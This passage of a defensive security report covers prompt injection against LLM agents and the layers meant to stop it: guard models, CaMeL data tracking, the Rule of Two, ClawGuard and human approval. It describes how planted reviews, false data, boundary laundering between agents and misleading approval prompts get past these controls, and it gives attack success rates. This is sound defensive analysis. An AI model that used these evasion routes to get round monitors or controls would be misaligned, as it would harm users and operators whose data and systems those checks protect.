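In another incident report, published on 18 March 2026, LiteLLM described how logging a guard's response could expose users' access keys. An operator can add a custom guard to the LiteLLM gateway, which records the guard's response. If the guard returned the whole request along with its verdict, the record could include the user's access keys in plain text. Administrators with access to the spending records could see the keys, as could anyone with access to the operator's monitoring system. LiteLLM rated the leak as high severity and gave its duration as unknown. It did not report that anyone stole the keys.

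This is the most direct example of a guard adding attack surface in a real product, because the leak could not have happened without a guard. Even a guard that correctly approved every request could have put every user's key in the log. Logging only the verdict, as suggested for the shop, would have prevented the leak.

LiteLLM also had a different flaw that did not involve a model, an SQL injection in the code that checks whether a user's key is valid. Every visitor has to pass this check, so it is one of the first pieces of code an outsider can reach. LiteLLM fixed the flaw in version 1.83.7 after receiving a report through its bug bounty programme.

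Protective code also caused an outage without an attack. When LiteLLM fails to reach a model, it retries and records each failure. In August 2026 a developer passed these records through an existing tool that hides passwords and keys. The tool copied each record together with the earlier records it referred to, so the history roughly doubled with every retry. At that rate, a one-kilobyte record grows to more than 30 gigabytes after 25 retries.

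The problem appeared in September, when one customer's model provider kept failing while a supporting database was also unreachable. LiteLLM reports that one process reached 61 gigabytes of memory and that the customer's service went down in two waves between 7 and 9 September. LiteLLM had fixed the error in a newer version on 3 September, but two days later it released the older version as stable without the fix. The retry failure resembled the one Kellogg had warned about and was caused by a measure meant to keep secrets out of the logs. Only one customer reported it, and it required two other simultaneous faults, so it is weak evidence of how often such outages occur.

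### Guards that approve actions

Deciding whether an agent's actions may run is harder than only withholding text, because mistakes take effect immediately. Claude Code's Auto Mode is the clearest deployed example of a guard that makes this decision. The tests described earlier counted successful attacks on it. Operators deciding whether to use such a guard also need to know how often it blocks legitimate actions and how often it approves harmful ones in daily use.

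The false-positive rate is fairly easy to measure in a deployed product, because users notice when the guard blocks an action, and a reviewer can decide whether the action was harmless.

Miss rates are much harder to establish because approved actions raise no alarm and harmful actions are rare. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, reviewers have to examine about 300,000 actions to find 30 harmful ones. If the guard misses 10% of them, they will find only three misses, which is too few for a reliable estimate. A developer can instead test the guard on a larger set of harmful actions written for the purpose, but the result then depends on which actions the developer thought to include.

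People who approve actions also miss some harmful ones. LM Studio, the program that ran the model in the forensic experiments, asks the user before each tool call by default, but it has a setting that approves every call with one click. Breitinger and colleagues consider these prompts a weak safeguard because an investigation involves so many approvals. They did not study investigators, so they have no figure for how many harmful calls a person would approve.

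### Attacks that leave no report

Case reports rarely cover failed attacks. When a guard withholds a hostile review, the attempt is recorded in a log that perhaps nobody reads. Suppose two shops each receive 1,000 hostile reviews a year, and one shop's guard stops 990 while the other's stops none. If a researcher publishes one successful attack on each, the public records look the same. EchoLeak shows that Microsoft's classifier could fail, but not how many other emails it had stopped.

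The reports are also a poor guide to which kinds of attack are common. Researchers have reason to look for data theft in famous products, because finding it brings rewards and publicity. A slow guard attracts less interest, and the operator may simply blame a busy server. Attempts to delay or silence guards could therefore be more common than the published cases suggest. They could also be rare, because stalling an assistant, unlike stealing data, usually makes no money. The Socket and Check Point findings establish only that somebody has written text meant to delay or silence a guard.

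LiteLLM accounts for most of the gateway software incidents described here, partly because it publishes detailed reports on its own failures. A vendor that published nothing would appear safer. The shop also can't use LiteLLM's record to replace its guess of a one-in-a-thousand chance of a theft at the guard's vendor. Attackers compromised LiteLLM twice in seven months, and picking a company for that reason guarantees a high rate, which would make the guess look far too low. A fair estimate would require choosing comparable vendors without regard to their incidents, then counting the incidents at all of them over the same period.

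The shop can measure part of its own risk without waiting for such a count. Breitinger and colleagues suggest running a known, harmless test instruction through a system before it reads real evidence, and repeating the test to detect when the system becomes vulnerable. The shop could plant a few reviews containing such instructions each week and record how many the guard flags, how long each check takes and what the assistant does with the ones that get through. This would show whether the guard had stopped working after an update, but it would not find attacks that nobody at the shop had thought of.

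## Controls that do not depend on a model's judgement

A limit on what the assistant can do may stop even attacks that nobody has thought of, which the shop's test reviews cannot reveal. Several designs extend such limits from the database to the whole agent. They restrict what a model can do after an attacker deceives it, on the assumption that this will happen sooner or later. The restrictions consist of code, rules and sometimes further models, which also add to the attack surface.

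### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They think general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable security guarantees, so each of their six patterns gives up some flexibility. The last column of the table follows from the parts each pattern needs.

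| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker's text can still do | What it adds to the attack surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | In the user's message, cause the wrong choice from the list | The code for each listed action |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the details of a planned call, such as an email's wording | The code that holds the agent to its plan |
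| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each item and returns a restricted answer, and the program combines the answers | Falsify the answer for its own item | One model call per item, without tools |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted text without tools | Falsify what the second model returns | A second model and the code between the two |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and models without tools | Falsify values inside the program | Software that runs a program written by a model |
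| Context minimisation | The program deletes the user's message once the model has turned it into a query | Distort the query | The code that decides what to delete |

The customer with the oak table asked for her delivery date by email and for other buyers' opinions on assembly. An action selector can handle the email.

1. A programmer writes a list of actions in advance. One of them is "email the signed-in customer her delivery date".
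2. The model reads the customer's message, and nothing else, and chooses that action.
3. Ordinary code takes the customer number from the sign-in, looks up the date and puts it into a prepared email.
4. The code sends the email to the address on the account. The model never receives the result.

The hostile review does not affect these steps. If the customer has pasted in an attacker's text, that text can at most change which listed action the assistant selects, so every listed action has to be safe to run by mistake. The drawback is that the assistant can't do anything the programmer left off the list.

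The question about assembly needs the reviews, and map-reduce lets the shop use them.

1. The program fetches the reviews of the table.
2. For each review, it starts a fresh model call without tools and asks whether the reviewer found assembly easy, found it hard or did not mention it.
3. The program discards any output other than those three answers.
4. Ordinary code counts the answers and tells the customer, for example, that 12 of 40 buyers found assembly hard.

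An instruction in the hostile review can now change only one vote, which the reviewer could have done anyway by lying about the table. The model in step 2 is as easy to deceive as a guard would be, but a mistake does much less harm because the defence doesn't depend on the model recognising the attack. The shop has to pay for 40 model calls, though it can make each call once, when the review is posted, and store the answer. This approach also loses detail, so a customer won't learn that one particular bolt is hard to reach unless somebody has made that a category.

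### Willison's two models

Fixed lists and categories don't suit an assistant that has to handle requests nobody has foreseen. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a more flexible arrangement. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them. If the user asks for a summary of her latest email, the arrangement works like this:

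1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it, stores it under the name $VAR1, and gives the model only the name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller sends the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to display $VAR2, and the controller shows the user the summary.

An instruction in the email can corrupt the summary, but it never reaches the model with the tools. Willison called his solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant much harder to build, and the protection fails if a single programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model. A corrupted summary can also trick the user into copying private data to an attacker's website.

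*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes another gap, which Google DeepMind found. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting, and says Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address from the notes. An attacker who can plant text in the notes can make that model return the attacker's address instead, and the privileged model then sends the document there without having read the planted text.

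### How CaMeL tracks data

CaMeL, Google DeepMind's successor to the two-model design, closes that gap by recording where each value came from. The planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the oak-table customer, it might look like this:

```
reviews = get_reviews("oak table")
summary = quarantined_model("Was assembly hard?", reviews)
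date = get_delivery_date(signed_in_customer)
send_email(recipient=account_address, body=date)
show(summary)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It labels each value with its source and with who may read it, and a value computed from others inherits their labels. The summary counts as untrusted because it comes from the reviews. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. If the policy trusts only the address on the account, the email above goes out. An address that the quarantined model had copied from a review, or from Bob's meeting notes, would fail the check, and the interpreter could ask the user to approve it.

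The quarantined model can be smaller than the planner and may run on the user's own computer. If it does, the company that supplies the planner never receives the emails or records. In this respect CaMeL can reduce the attack surface, whereas a guard run by an outside vendor enlarges it. CaMeL adds the interpreter, its policies and a second model without tools.

### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee in two parts. The first, control-flow integrity, means that the agent can make only the tool calls in a plan derived from the user's request and other trusted information. Outside data may decide which of the plan's existing branches runs, but cannot add a new one. The second is that the system enforces its security policies on every tool call. If CaMeL runs without policies, only the first part remains, and an attacker can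 again redirect a planned email.

Neither part guarantees a true answer. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, an injection that reaches the quarantined model can alter the value of a variable. If the review makes that model report that the oak table collapses under a plate, the program makes the same tool calls it would have made otherwise, but the customer gets a false answer. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, lists further gaps. CaMeL assumes that the user's request is trustworthy and the policies are correct. It doesn't rule out side channels, which reveal information indirectly, or harmful combinations of steps that are each permitted.

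False data is a serious weakness. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant misleading data instead of instructions, for example by imitating the separators between fields. On AgentDojo, these attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against an undefended agent, while injected instructions succeeded only 0.2% of the time. An attacker may therefore do better against a recent model by planting false data than by injecting instructions. The data attacks also succeeded 25.0% of the time against CaMeL without policies, because the quarantined model extracted the wrong values. A simpler defence based on randomisation reduced their success rate to 28.7%, close to CaMeL's, and the agent completed 83.3% of its tasks.

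CaMeL blocks almost all injected instructions but makes the agent much less useful. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested it on three parts of AgentDojo, with both a fixed set of attacks and newly generated ones. With GPT-5.4-mini, 1.8% of each kind of attack succeeded, and the agent completed 52.6% of its tasks when it was not under attack. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 0.3% and 28.1%. The choice of model probably affects usefulness this much because the model has to write its plan in advance and anticipate what the data will look like.

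*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's policies halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks it completed. The paper's own agent, which also tracks the source of every value, matched the share CaMeL completed with its policies off and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The drop may therefore come from CaMeL's design rather than from data tracking in general, but the comparison covers one small set of tasks and was made by the designers of the rival system.

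### Agents that pass work to each other

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL without policies. One coordinated the work, one queried a database and one sent messages. They asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, and planted an instruction in the database. The coordinating agent correctly handled the summary as data it must not obey. But it put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treats whatever it receives as its user's instructions. The messaging agent's planner read the planted text and added an email to an outside address to its plan.

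Every agent kept to its own plan, yet the system sent the applicants' details to a stranger. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Their remedy uses separate channels for instructions and data between agents, so that the labels are preserved when one agent hands over to another. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. The 0.2% suggests that this benchmark seldom triggers the flaw, but an attacker who knows about the flaw can target it. The extra channel made the agents less useful, though only modestly so for the strongest models.

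### The Rule of Two

A shop that doesn't want to build an interpreter can instead limit which abilities come together. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's "lethal trifecta" into a rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrusted input;
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside.

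Willison's third element was only a way to send data out, while Meta's also covers actions such as deleting a file. An agent that needs all three elements should work only under supervision, through human approval or another reliable check.

The simplest version of the shop's assistant has all three. The shop could remove A by keeping reviews away from the assistant, remove B by answering questions about reviews in a session without access to the customer database, or restrict C by letting the assistant email only the address on the account. The assistant could also change which of the three it has during a session. In Meta's example, an agent first browses the internet, then loses the ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems.

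The rule adds almost nothing to the attack surface because it takes abilities away from the agent, but it is coarse. Even a session that only handles deliveries has property A, because the customer's own message is untrusted. In that session, limiting the agent's access to the customer's own records and address protects the shop. Meta notes that the rule doesn't prevent misinformation in an agent's answers and doesn't replace the principle of giving each component as few privileges as possible.

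### Checking every tool call

The Rule of Two shapes an agent before it starts work, while a policy check decides on each tool call as the agent proposes it. Under "default deny", the program refuses any call that no rule expressly allows. In guidance from September 2026, Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, call this the most critical pattern for securing agents. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, they also want every high-impact action to go to a person, regardless of the system's confidence that the action is safe. Actions need checking as well as identities because, according to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it may do there.

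Parts of the AWS and SANS guidance create new targets. The guidance recommends circuit breakers, which automatically suspend an agent that crosses a threshold. An attacker who can push the agent over the threshold can shut it down, much as forged packets could make a network monitor harm the network it protected. The guidance also calls for permanently storing every prompt, tool call and response. Investigators need this record, but it carries the same risks as a guard's log.

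In *ClawGuard*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) built and tested a four-step system of this type for OpenClaw, a widely used agent framework.

1. The operator sets basic rules that no later step can override, such as a ban on reading stored passwords.
2. Before the agent uses any tool, its model reads the user's request and proposes rules for that task, covering websites, files and commands. The user can correct them.
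3. A program compares each tool call with the rules. It blocks the call if any part of it is forbidden, allows it if every part is permitted and otherwise asks the user. If no answer comes in time, it blocks the call.
4. When the agent wants to use a new "skill", a reusable file of instructions and scripts, a model inspects the file first. The program stores a favourable verdict for later sessions.

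Ordinary code enforces the rules in step 3. A model drafts some of them, but it does so before any outside text arrives, so an attacker can't influence the wording. In step 4, a guard model inspects the attacker's file, and text in that file could sway its decision. If the model admits the file by mistake, the file stays admitted until somebody changes it.

The tests used five models. The averages for attacks hidden in skills and tools were as follows.

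| Where the attack was | Attacks stopped without ClawGuard | Attacks stopped with ClawGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Skill files (SkillInject) | 56.7% | 86.7% |
| Tool descriptions (MCPTox) | 62.1% | 89.5% |
| Tool descriptions and responses (MCP Security Bench) | 75.9% | 94.2% |

Without ClawGuard, every model stopped at least 92.8% of the attacks in three older collections, where the attacks were planted in web pages and similar content. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped all of them, so ClawGuard could not improve their results.

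The agent kept 87.4% of its original usefulness without any user approvals, and 95.1% with up to three approvals per task. In the security tests, the program refused every request for approval, so nobody measured how many attacks succeed when a real user can grant those requests. The protection results in the table therefore correspond to the 87.4% figure.

The skill-file attacks that survived on GPT-5.4 distorted the agent's output without any clearly suspicious tool call. One told the agent to give certain websites a high score without reviewing them. This is the same false-answer problem, which rules about files and websites can't catch. ClawGuard also protected weaker models less well. On the weakest model, it raised the share of data thefts stopped from 41% to 67% in tests with suspicious skills from a public collection. Zhao and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to the model's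 role in writing the rules and inspecting the skills.

### Wrong rules, faulty interpreters and tired people

A wrong rule fails every time, unlike a guard that misses 1% of attacks. If the shop's policy allows emails to whatever address is on the account, and an attacker has changed that address, the policy will approve every email to the attacker. Somebody also has to keep the rules up to date. Willison writes that after two decades in web security he still hasn't fully mastered Amazon's permission system, and he is nervous about any design that expects ordinary users to write policies.

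The code that enforces the rules can also have bugs. Garby and colleagues found two leaks in CaMeL's tracking. In the first, a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it to "poor" only if the customer's balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so the interpreter never marks the variable as derived from the balance, even though the value "rich" shows that the balance isn't low. The second leak is outside the interpreter, in ordinary code that reruns a program after a failure. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, and enough attempts can reveal the whole secret one bit at a time.

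An outsider who posts a review doesn't write CaMeL's programs, so he could exploit the leaks only if the planner happened to produce a suitable one. The bigger problem is that the leaks undermine a claim of certainty. Garby and colleagues respond with an interpreter whose protections they have proved in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Such bugs are also easier to fix than a guard model's blind spots.

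Almost all of these designs rely on human approval as a last resort. Willison predicted in 2023, without measurements, that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, which would make approval fail as a security measure. An employee who gives an agent 50 tasks a day, with three approvals per task, would have to answer 150 requests, nearly all of them about harmless actions.

Approval also fails if the person sees the wrong question. *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, Brauchler's talk at the 2025 Black Hat security conference, shows a user agreeing to a friend request while the model transfers money. The program should therefore build the question from the tool call itself, not from the model's description of it. For the shop, it makes sense to reserve approval for rare actions that are hard to undo, such as large refunds.

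### Three views of guard models

Brauchler, who leads AI security work at the consultancy NCC Group, would still allow guards, but only as a supplement to other controls. He calls them "defense-in-depth measures, not first-order security controls" and expects attackers to get past every one. He compares them to web application firewalls, which filter traffic to a website, and imagines a history in which these filters became the web's first and often only defence while the flaws in the sites behind them remained. He thinks any model, including a "watchdog" model, deserves only as much trust as the least trusted text it has read.

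Willison goes further and calls the idea of protecting models with additional models "fundamentally flawed". He is objecting to defences that work only if a model recognises the attack. His own 2023 design uses two models, as does CaMeL, which he welcomed as a defence that "doesn't use more AI". He also suggested an exception: a model that warns users when a text seems to be luring them into copying out their data. He thought it would be acceptable for this model to be overcautious because it only gives warnings.

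Developers who deploy guards in layers think a fallible guard is still worth having. Meta publishes several guards and calls defence in depth "a critical component" where a single layer may well fail. For now it prefers ordinary software and human approval for satisfying its Rule of Two, but it is also researching "oversight agents" that could take over the approvals. OpenAI's guide covers permissions and identities, which are compatible with either view. Zabihi (2025), who co-founded the guard vendor Superagent and so has a commercial interest in the question, replies directly to Willison. He grants that Willison was "mostly right at the time", because the guards of 2022 either blocked too much or were vulnerable to the same attacks as the model behind them, but argues that builders can now use AI to defend agents in a meaningful way.

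The test results support part of Zabihi's claim. PromptArmor stopped every fixed attack in one comparison, which GPT-3 could hardly have done. But Willison's objection still holds wherever an attacker can search for a text that gets through.

Brauchler and Meta both want firm limits first and guards second, so they differ less than their tone suggests. They disagree mainly over what a guard may replace. Willison's demand for complete confidence is the right standard for whatever stands between a hostile review and the customer database. An oversight agent that took over approvals there would have to meet that standard, and no guard tested so far does. The standard is too strict when a guard only backs up a firm limit, because the guard then only has to be useful enough to justify running it. The case for guards is stronger still against false answers, because CaMeL, the Rule of Two and ClawGuard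 all do little to prevent them.

### Rules for adding a guard

Brauchler recommends looking for a design's weak points by imagining that an attacker replaces each model that reads untrusted data, and working out what the attacker could do. If the shop's guard can only answer "allow" or "withhold", an attacker in its place could let the hostile review through or suppress honest ones. If the guard can also query the database or send email, the attacker can get the customer records. The first rule is therefore that a guard should have no privileges. It needs no tools, credentials or memory of earlier checks, and the program should reject any output other than the expected labels. A guard that removes passages, as PromptArmor does, can follow this rule if the program only deletes words it finds in the original text and never inserts the guard's own.

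The second rule is to limit how many tokens the guard can write in each check, so that planted text cannot keep it writing. If the shop allows 300 tokens per check and 20 checks per task, an attacker can make the guard write at most 6,000 tokens in one task. The shop also needs to limit how many tasks each customer can start.

Because of the ceiling, some checks will end without a verdict. The third rule is therefore to decide beforehand, for each action, whether the program then allows it (fails open) or blocks it (fails closed). A refund, for example, can fail closed and wait for an employee.

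The last rule is to remove a guard whose benefit nobody can measure. The measurement has to compare the complete system with and without the guard, since a guard tested alone gets credit for attacks that the other controls would have stopped. Suppose those controls already hold the attack success rate to 0.2%, and injections appear at the earlier rate of 10 in 10,000 tasks. Even if a guard with a 1% false-positive rate stopped every remaining attack, it would be worth adding only if one compromise did more harm than about 5,000 blocked tasks.

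The guard may have a real benefit that is too small to detect. If 0.2% of attacks succeed without the guard, the shop would need about 1,500 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing even one succeed. But the false alarms, the delays and the vendor's copy of the customer data are there from the first day, even if the guard has no benefit. A shop that wants to keep the guard can have it alert staff instead of blocking, which removes the harm from false positives while the shop collects evidence. The shop should also test the guard on false answers, where the other controls offer little help and a benefit should be easier to find.
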